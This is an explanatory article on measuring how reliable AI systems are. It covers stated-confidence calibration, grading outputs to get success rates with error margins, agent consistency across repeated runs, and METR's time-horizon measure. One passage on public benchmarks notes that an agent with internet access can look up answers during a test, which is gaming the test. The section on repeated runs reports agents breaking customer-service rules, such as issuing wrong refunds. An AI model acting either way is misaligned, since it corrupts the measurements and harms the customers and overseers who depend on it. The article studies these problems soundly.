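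When Gemma 3 4B was trained with almost no examples of low confidence, it learned to state high confidence almost every time. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) collected ten of the model's answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten were right. The preregistered plan was to use only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that it would not learn wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those that would have taught the model to state low confidence. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

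Cacioli then ran an unplanned version with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same confidences in shuffled order stayed at chance. But the successful model almost always gave one of two figures, 95% or 5%. Answers given 95% confidence were right 77% of the time, and those given 5% were right 22% of the time. The model's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, even though both figures were about 17 points off. Platt scaling could easily correct those levels, since the model now separated its right and wrong answers fairly well. Training also changed the answers themselves, and accuracy fell by 7.5 points. The result comes from one small model and one training run.

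### Agents trained to predict their own failure

For an agent, the outcome that matters comes at the end of a task, perhaps dozens of steps after the agent states its confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated environment. At every step, the agent stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. After the attempt, a Brier-based reward scored each probability against the result.

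Across four versions of the reward, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. The agent completed about 20% of its attempts, but failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Hathidara notes that an agent that stated the average success rate for steps, 5.7%, at every step would have an ECE near zero. Its Brier score would be 0.057 × 0.943, or about 0.054, while the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

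Discrimination improved somewhat, with AUROC for the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. This could help an operator decide early which tasks to hand to a person.

Hathidara also separated two abilities that this AUROC combines: recognising which tasks the agent will fail, and recognising which of several attempts at the same task will fail. The improvement was in the first ability. For attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and no version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance. In TextWorld, a second text environment, training improved the comparison between attempts, but only in the early steps. So the ALFWorld agent mostly learned which tasks were hard for it. Separate success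 rates for different kinds of task might give some of the same information.

### What a self-report adds to a success rate

A success rate is the same for every answer in a group, whereas stated confidence is about one particular answer. If a model gets 91% of trivia questions right, a user can't tell from that figure whether a given answer is among the 9% that are wrong. Li, Wu and colleagues raise a similar objection to training models on group averages, because doing so assumes that all the questions in a group are equivalent.

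Meyer and colleagues' trivia experiment strongly supports this argument. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three more answers. Without correction, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.03 and 0.05. On these questions, a user who checked only the low-confidence answers would have found most of the errors, whereas a success rate alone would not have shown which answers to check.

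The experiment was small, with 99 questions and fewer than ten errors per model. Automatic marking had also counted four right answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5 as wrong, and a right answer marked wrong looks exactly like overconfidence. When the researchers asked for confidence in the same answers again, using different wording with the same meaning, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

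Recalibration sorts answers by self-reported confidence and uses graded outcomes to set the corrected confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that recalibration gave nearly every method a low expected calibration error (ECE), even methods that had originally been more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. The paper attributes this to the recalibration itself learning from the grades.

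In the example of the 100 answers, the recalibrated 75% is trustworthy only because 45 of the 60 answers marked "90%" were right. The count would have been the same if the system had marked them "A" instead. The 75% also has a margin of error, because it is based on 60 cases. The confidence can come from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. Li, Wu and colleagues trained a Llama model to judge GPT-4o's answers, and the Llama model's confidence was better calibrated than GPT-4o's own (average ECE of 0.10 compared with 0.16) and slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

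### When the tasks, the prompt or the model change

A recalibrated figure reflects how often the system was right under the conditions in which someone graded its answers. Suppose the users of the example system begin to ask harder questions, and only half of the answers given at 90% confidence are now right. The old curve will still turn 90% into 75%. The model's stated confidence can adjust to the change, but only if it also tracks difficulty in the new setting. The model may then state a lower confidence, such as 60%, more often.

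The ranking of answers by confidence does not always survive a change in the questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the ranking held up better than the confidence levels when the subject changed. But on biomedical questions with an extreme change in difficulty, the paper found an AUROC of about 0.5, which means that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance. Newly graded answers could then be used to correct the average confidence, but there would still be no useful ranking.

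Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a system answered only when a score based on token probabilities passed a threshold meant to keep the risk of error within 10%. With a more formal prompt, the risk was 7.8%. A prompt that asked for reasoning raised it to 20.3%, and resetting the threshold using graded examples with that prompt lowered it to 6.7%. According to the paper, this takes a few hundred examples.

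The evidence on new model versions bears only indirectly on stated confidence, because it comes from models that grade other texts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of AI essay graders and found a clear difference in severity in all five comparisons. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), the share of verdicts that changed was 12 to 35 percentage points higher when moving to a new version than when running the same version twice. If stated confidence shifts in the same way, a curve fitted to one version may be wrong for the next, and a provider can replace a model without changing its name. A developer who keeps a set of graded questions can run them again after each update and refit the curve. Without new grades, the developer cannot directly check whether the old curve still fits.

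## How to derive a reliability figure from observed outcomes

Grading a system's answers on a defined kind of task and counting how often they are right gives a reliability figure that doesn't depend on the system's statements about itself, including its stated confidence. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding what to count takes most of the work and causes most of the mistakes.

Suppose an office uses an AI system to read suppliers' invoices and enter them in its accounts. To find out how often the entries are right, the office compares 200 of them with the original invoices and finds that 184, or 92%, are correct.

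### Defining success and choosing the cases

The reliability figure depends on what counts as correct. Suppose each entry has ten fields, such as the date, the supplier and the total, and each of the 16 faulty entries has one wrong field. The system then got 92% of the invoices right and 99.2% of the fields (1,984 of 2,000). An office that pays invoices without further checks needs the invoice figure, because a single wrong field can send money to the wrong account. The definition also has to cover invoices that the system declines to read. If the office excludes them, it should report how many there were, since a system that declines everything difficult will do well on the rest.

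The office should settle all this before it grades anything. *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they leave out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published it as joint guidance from public AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union.

The cases should come from real use, such as a random sample of the invoices the office received in the past three months. A vendor's demonstration files would probably be too easy, and a folder of invoices that staff had complained about would be too hard. The International Network also recommends testing under the conditions of actual use, with similar prompts and similarly complex tasks.

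Invoices used to improve the system can't also be used to measure it. If the office rewords its instructions until the system reads a set of invoices well, the final score on that set will be too high, because the wording was chosen to suit those invoices. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for such adjustments and keeping 20% to 30% for the final measurement. This leaves a small office with few invoices for measurement. With 150 invoices for adjustments and 50 for measurement, a result of 46 out of 50 would still be 92%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%.

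### Grading without the system's help

Someone then has to establish the right answer for each invoice. A clerk who sees the system's entry first may accept a plausible misreading, for the same reasons that people over-rely on confident answers. It is safer for the clerk to enter the invoice from the original before seeing the system's entry, and then compare the two.

Clerks make mistakes too, and this matters more when the system is accurate. Suppose the office marks the system wrong on four of 160 typed invoices, but the clerk misread two of those four. The system's real failure rate is then 1.25% instead of 2.5%. Rechecking every disagreement would find such cases, but it would miss any where the clerk and the system made the same mistake.

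Published tests can also have faulty answer keys. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese, looked for items that strong models tended to get wrong and weak models right, which can be a sign of an error in the key. Across four tasks, between 11% and 30% of the items showed this pattern. Many of the worst cases in one task were matters of judgement, so the pattern helps identify items for a person to review but doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

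Faulty answer keys can distort measured calibration even more than accuracy. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues report removing tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. The agents' confidence then matched their results better in almost every case, because right answers were no longer marked wrong.

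Many evaluators now use a language model as the grader, because it is much cheaper than a person. The danger is that the grader misreads the same smudged digit as the system and approves the entry. If a is the system's true success rate, s the share of right entries that the grader approves, and f the share of wrong entries that it approves, the measured rate is

measured rate = a × s + (1 − a) × f

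Suppose the system gets 70% of handwritten invoices right, and the grader approves 98% of the right entries and half of the wrong ones. The measured rate is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 84%. Grading more invoices would narrow the margin of error around 84% without bringing the figure closer to 70%. A grader's errors can also depend on which system it is grading, as *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design* (2026) found when models judged each other's exam questions. A grader that works well for one system may therefore not work well for another.

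The International Network therefore recommends checking automated grades against human ones on a representative sample. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses the sample to correct the overall figure. In the simplest version, the office would take the average automated grade for all the invoices and add the average difference on the sample (human grade minus automated grade). If human grades were 14 points lower on average, an automated average of 84% would become 70%. The office also has to include the human sample's margin of error in the result.

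### The margin of error

Another 200 invoices from the same three months would probably have given a slightly different count. The simplest margin of error is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

where p̂ is the observed success rate and n the number of cases. This gives 88% to 96% for the invoices. But the formula fails when a system is almost always right. If all 200 entries had been correct, the margin would be zero, as if the system could never make a mistake.

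The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true rate p that is compatible with the observed one, in the sense that

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.92 and n = 200, the interval is (0.9296 ± 0.0388) / 1.0192, or 87% to 95%. If the office repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The office would need roughly four times as many invoices to halve the interval's width.

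When a test finds no failures at all, there is a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a system that makes no mistakes in 100 invoices could still have a failure rate as high as about 3%. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000, the office would need about 3,000 invoices without a mistake. The Wilson interval gives an upper limit of 3.7% for the same 100 invoices, because it allows for error in both directions and the rule of three only in one.

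These formulas assume that the cases are independent. If the 40 handwritten invoices in the sample had come from four firms, ten from each, a system that couldn't read one firm's handwriting would fail on most of that firm's invoices. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With a correlation of 0.3, the 40 invoices would contain about as much information as 11 independent ones. For the same reason, the office can't treat its 2,000 fields as 2,000 independent cases.

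What the interval should cover depends on the question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report* (2026), benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The office needs generalized accuracy because it wants to know about future invoices, and the Wilson interval is suitable for that.

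The report also tests generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how capable each system is and how difficult each question is. In the simplest version, the two determine the probability p of a right answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = capability − difficulty

NIST found that this approach, applied to data from 22 language models, gave estimates similar to simple averages but with narrower intervals. It needs more assumptions, though evaluators can partly test them against the data. Another option is a Bayesian credible interval, which *Don't Pass@𝑘* recommends for comparing models when there are few test results.

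None of these intervals corrects for a biased sample or a bad grader. NIST's draft guidance on automated tests (AI 800-2), as quoted in the Princeton comment, also notes that the analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, although changing these can change the results. The true uncertainty is therefore usually at least as large as the published margin.

### Why one figure misleads

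In the invented sample, 160 invoices were typed and 40 were handwritten.

| Invoices | Correct | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 184 of 200 | 92% | 87% to 95% |
| Typed | 156 of 160 | 97.5% | 94% to 99% |
| Handwritten | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |

Someone who applies the overall figure to a handwritten invoice will expect the system to be wrong about one time in 12. In the sample, it was wrong on 12 of 40 handwritten invoices, or nearly one in three. Even a sample of 20,000 invoices in the same proportions wouldn't solve this. The office would have a very precise figure of 92%, but it would still be far too high for handwritten invoices. It would also be too low for typed invoices, so people might waste time checking them.

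The split helps the office decide what to check. If a clerk checks all 40 handwritten invoices and catches every error in them, only four of the 16 errors get through. Checking 40 invoices at random would let about 13 through.

Separate success rates for each kind of invoice also let people with a different mix work out their own figure, by multiplying each rate by that kind's share and adding the results. For the original office, this gives 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 70% = 92%. For a building company whose invoices are half handwritten, it gives 0.5 × 97.5% + 0.5 × 70%, or about 84%, plus or minus roughly 7 points. This assumes that the company's handwritten invoices are about as hard to read as the original office's.

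Choosing the split is harder, because people aren't good at guessing what an AI system will find difficult. The people who wrote the science questions in GPQA Diamond also labelled their difficulty, but NIST found that these labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. The subject mattered more, and chemistry questions were especially hard. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) likewise warns that human intuitions about AI systems' weak points are unreliable because the systems' capabilities are "jagged".

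The office should therefore look for features that the 16 failures share. But if it tries 20 splits, one will probably look significant by chance, so it should test any split it finds on new invoices. The office can also draw extra invoices of the kind it knows least about. About 320 handwritten invoices would narrow the interval for handwriting to 5 points either way. The office would have to grade 1,600 invoices to get that many from a random sample with the same proportions. If it oversamples one kind, it has to weight each kind's results by its real share of all invoices to get an overall figure.

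### Which past cases should count?

A handwritten invoice might also be two pages long, come from a particular building firm, and have been photographed on a phone. Each of these features puts it in a different class of past cases, probably with a different success rate. Philosophers and statisticians call the choice between such classes the reference-class problem. The cases in a narrower class resemble the new invoice more closely, but there are fewer of them. In the extreme, the class contains only the new invoice, so there are no past results to use.

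Suppose that eight of the 40 handwritten invoices came from the building firm, and the system got five of them right. The success rate is 62.5%, but the Wilson interval runs from 31% to 86%, so the office can hardly tell whether the system does worse on the firm's invoices than on other handwritten ones.

For an invoice with its own probability p_case of success, and a class of n past cases with a true success rate of p_class, the expected squared error of using the class's observed rate is

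(p_class − p_case)² + p_class × (1 − p_class) / n

The first term is the error from using cases that are different, and the second is the error from having few cases. If the system's true success rate is 60% for this firm, 70% for all handwritten invoices and 92% overall, the typical errors, which are the square roots of these sums, are as follows:

| Class | Past cases | Typical error for the firm's next invoice |
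|---|---|---|
| All invoices | 200 | 32 points |
| Handwritten | 40 | 12 points |
| Handwritten, from this firm | 8 | 17 points |

The middle class is best here. If the system's true success rate for the firm were only 40%, the narrow class would be better, despite having so few cases. The office doesn't know the true rates, so it can't use this formula to choose a class, but it doesn't have to choose just one.

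One way is to combine the narrow class with the broader one. If the firm has k successes in n cases and the broader class has a success rate of p₀, the combined estimate is

(k + m × p₀) / (n + m)

where m is the weight of the broader class, expressed as a number of cases. With m = 20, the estimate for the firm is (5 + 20 × 0.7) / (8 + 20), or 68%. As the firm sends more invoices, its own results count for more. The office can estimate m from how much success rates differ between firms, and a small difference means a large m.

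This formula comes from the beta-binomial model, which researchers also use for AI tests with few results per task. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) extends the model to allow for several groups of tasks with different typical success rates. With five attempts per task, the extended model's estimates closely followed those from 80 attempts. That experiment used repeated attempts at the same tasks, but it relied on the same principle of using other cases to make up for missing data.

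Narrower classes can help only if failures depend on features of the case. NIST compared two sets of questions, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Models averaged about 83% on both, but their results on the table questions varied more from question to question and less when they repeated the same question. Sorting questions by type can therefore explain more of the failures on the table questions than on the logic questions, where more of the variation came from models answering the same question differently.

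### Predicting success on a single item

A more ambitious approach is to describe each task by what it requires, then predict whether a given system will succeed at it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics for this, most of which rate how much a task demands of a particular ability or kind of knowledge. Ratings run from 0 (no demand) to "5+". A puzzle about what another person believes might get 4 for social understanding and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The other two rubrics rate how unusual the task is and how much work it involves, and a separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

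A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks. The researchers then recorded which items each of 15 language models answered correctly and trained a statistical model to predict success from the ratings. The ratings also provide a reason for the prediction. Suppose a system's levels for four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because it has only level 2 of the second ability and the task requires level 4.

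The researchers compared this predictor with two others that worked from the text of the questions. One was a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, that they had trained to predict success, and the other used numerical representations of the words, called embeddings. The table shows the average AUROC:

| Items used for testing | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
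| From the same tasks as the training items | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Using a model's average accuracy as the prediction for every item would score 0.5, or chance, in every row. The predictions from the demand ratings were also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. Once the items had ratings, training the predictor took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the trained language model.

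These are good results, but they don't show that the method would work equally well within one narrow job. The 63 tasks range from very easy to very hard, so their items are easier to rank than 40 handwritten invoices. The method's performance on new benchmarks also fell most for the reasoning models, from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very difficult items, which would be a bigger problem for the more capable models released since. The rubrics also apply only to text, so the office would need its own ratings for features such as legibility and photo quality.

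Other methods assess whole tasks instead of single items. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* proposes weighting the abilities a job requires by their importance and comparing them with a system's measured abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) predicts success rates from small numbers of graded items, as few as 16 in one of its tests. It scores the predictions on other items, because using the same items to make and check a prediction would distort the comparison.

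The office could also define classes by the model's stated confidence, as recalibration does. Whichever method it uses, it should check the predictions against newly graded invoices.

### Dating the figure and tying it to a version

A reliability figure describes a system as it was at the time of the test, so the office's records should give the exact model version, the provider and the instructions to the model. The rest of the entry might read: "92% of 200 invoices correct (95% interval 87% to 95%); typed 97.5%, handwritten 70%; random sample of invoices received March to May 2026; graded by a clerk from the originals".

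The provider matters because, according to the International Network, companies offering the same model can serve versions that differ materially in capability. A company may, for example, store the model's parameters with less precision to save money, or make a mistake in the software that runs it. Such changes are hard to detect from an overall score. The Network suggests comparing a few results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences.

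The office can check whether an update to the model, announced or not, has made a difference by running the same 200 invoices again. Suppose the system now gets 175 right, or 87.5%, with a Wilson interval of 82% to 91%. Because both tests used the same invoices, the office can compare the results invoice by invoice, which may reveal a change even though this interval overlaps with the earlier one of 87% to 95%. If ten invoices went from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right, that is much stronger evidence of a change than the difference between the overall scores. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

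Rerunning old invoices won't reveal a change in the invoices the office receives. If the office takes on many new suppliers, it needs a fresh sample. A regular sample of, say, 50 recent invoices a month would cover changes in both the system and the invoices, although each month's figure would have a wide margin of error.

### Why a public benchmark score is rarely the right figure

A public benchmark provides a ready-made success rate, often measured on thousands of items, but for most users it is the rate for the wrong reference class. Zhou and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. That figure doesn't distinguish easy AIME problems from hard ones. It is a poor guide even to the model's average on other mathematics tests, and a poorer one to how well the model reads invoices.

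The format of a test also affects the score. A model can guess on multiple-choice questions, and evaluators can make a test harder just by combining many simple tasks into one item and requiring every answer to be right. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks require abilities other than the one they are supposed to measure, or don't cover a full range of difficulty. Evaluators may also have adjusted their prompts to get the best performance from a model, while users' prompts are less polished.

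Public test items can also end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out, and score higher than it would on new items. An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. Keeping the items secret reduces the risk that they end up in the training data. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An office's own invoices have a similar advantage if no one has used them to train the model.

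Keeping test items secret doesn't make them resemble a user's work, however. NIST published a draft framework in August 2026 that is meant to help. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it offers organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on general tests.

Public scores are still useful for deciding which systems to try. A model that does badly on every test of document reading is unlikely to do well on invoices. Once the office has narrowed the choice to two or three systems, a few hundred of its own graded invoices will usually be a better guide than a leaderboard. For some decisions, even a small sample is enough. If a system reads 28 of 40 handwritten invoices correctly, the office can't tell whether the true rate is 60% or 80%, but it can conclude that someone should check the system's work on those invoices.

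## Reliability figures for agents on repeated and long tasks

An office that uses AI only to read invoices can correct a wrong entry before any money moves, but an agent that also pays the invoices acts on its own entries. It may do the same job every day, or work for hours before anyone checks the result. Its success rate is still useful, but two agents with the same rate can differ in ways that matter to the people who depend on them.

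### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks five times. The steady agent always completes 90 of the tasks and always fails the other 10. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Both fail about 50 of their 500 attempts, but the erratic agent fails at least once on about 41 tasks, compared with 10 for the steady agent.

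Researchers use two measures to show this difference. If p_t is the agent's chance of completing task t, T is the number of tasks, and attempts are independent,

pass@k = (1/T) × Σ (1 − (1 − p_t)^k)

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ p_t^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

Rabanser and colleagues also define outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p_t − 1)² over the tasks, where p_t is the agent's chance of success on task t. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task.

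| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

An outcome consistency of 0.64 means that two attempts at the same task have the same result 82% of the time. The measure has to be read together with the success rate, because an agent that fails every task also scores 1. It also comes out too high when each task has only a few attempts. With five attempts, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average, and an agent whose results were coin tosses would score 0.2 instead of 0.

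The erratic agent isn't always the worse choice. If a program can test the result, the agent can try again until the result passes. If the task has a single answer, taking the majority answer from three attempts raises the success rate from 90% to 97%. Neither method helps the steady agent, but its users can find out which 10 tasks it fails and give those to a person. The erratic agent is a bigger problem when nobody checks its work, or when an attempt can't be undone, as with a refund sent to the wrong customer.

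### What repeated runs show about current agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and combining it with the contents of a file. In the other, τ-bench, the agent talks to simulated airline customers, changes their bookings and issues refunds.

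Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then changed the conditions, by rewording the instructions in five ways, making tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, or changing the names and formats of the data. They used the results to measure four dimensions of reliability:

- Consistency covers whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
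- Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions, divided by the normal success rate and capped at 1.
- Predictability covers the calibration and discrimination of the agent's stated confidence, and the overall score uses the Brier score for it.
- Safety combines how often the agent breaks rules, such as those on checking a customer's identity, with how serious the violations are.

The overall score averages the first three and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. The score improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy rose substantially. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, but they don't rule out other explanations.

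Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even with random sampling turned off wherever the provider allowed it. The newest models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each attempt but carry them out in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to predict.

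Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats but had more trouble with reworded instructions. For example, an agent could handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". The newest models were only modestly better at this, and models differed a lot. An office that tests an agent with one carefully written instruction may therefore overestimate how well it will handle the varied instructions its staff give it.

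Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and the Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

Recent models also broke the rules less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

### Faulty tasks and other limits of the evidence

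The τ-bench results come from only 26 of the benchmark's original 50 airline tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that removing the faulty tasks improved calibration and raised accuracy for all the agents and safety for nearly all, but did not reliably improve consistency or robustness. A wrong answer key doesn't make an agent look inconsistent, because an agent that does the right thing five times gets the same wrong grade each time.

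The remaining 26 tasks are a small sample, and repeating each one five times does not make the sample more representative of other customers' requests. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a narrow part of what agents do. They used a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and another scaffold might give different results. A language model judged the safety violations and could have made mistakes. Turning off random sampling may have made the agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use. The choice of measures and their weights is partly subjective.

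### Does reliability follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues also mention the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would not need separate reliability measures. This is true at the extreme. An agent that completes 99% of attempts must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96, because it has too few failures to be very inconsistent. But an agent that completes 70% of attempts can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.16 to 1, so its success rate doesn't show how consistent it is.

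The experiments partly support the objection. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their attempts vary more.

The overall reliability score also depends more on capability than the researchers intend. Suppose an agent states its exact success rate as its confidence on every task. Its predictability score, 1 minus the Brier score, is 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, although its stated confidence does not distinguish successes from failures in either case. Rising accuracy alone should therefore have raised the overall score somewhat, which makes the small improvement more surprising.

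### How the time horizon works

An agent's success rate on short tasks is weak evidence of how it will do on long ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance across task lengths with the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent spends. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

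To estimate these lengths, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

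horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon, h, of 4 hours and a b of 1. Its 80% horizon is 4 × 0.25 hours, or 1 hour, and its 95% horizon is 4 × 0.053 hours, or about 13 minutes. If b were 2, the 50% horizon would be the same, but the 80% horizon would be 2 hours and the 95% horizon about 55 minutes. People therefore can't tell from a 50% horizon alone how long a task they can safely delegate.

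For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and an agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes its estimated 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needed it to succeed on every one of many attempts could rely on it for only about a third of these tasks.

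### Why the longest horizons are poorly measured

The uncertainty grows with the horizon. The first four rows of this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
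| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation error that had made the curves too shallow, which raised recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. The figures in the first four rows predate the correction.

The intervals are wide mainly because there are few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those and estimated the rest. No task takes more than 30 hours, so there is little evidence of where a strong agent's success rate falls off. A few tasks can also change the result considerably. Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public tasks, and leaving out all the public tasks cuts its 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

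The human times are uncertain too. METR found that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's typical time, and that an estimated time is usually within a factor of four. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of how long a task a particular agent can do.

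Because of the curve's shape, a model's 50% horizon can also fall when its results improve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on those tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves can change the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

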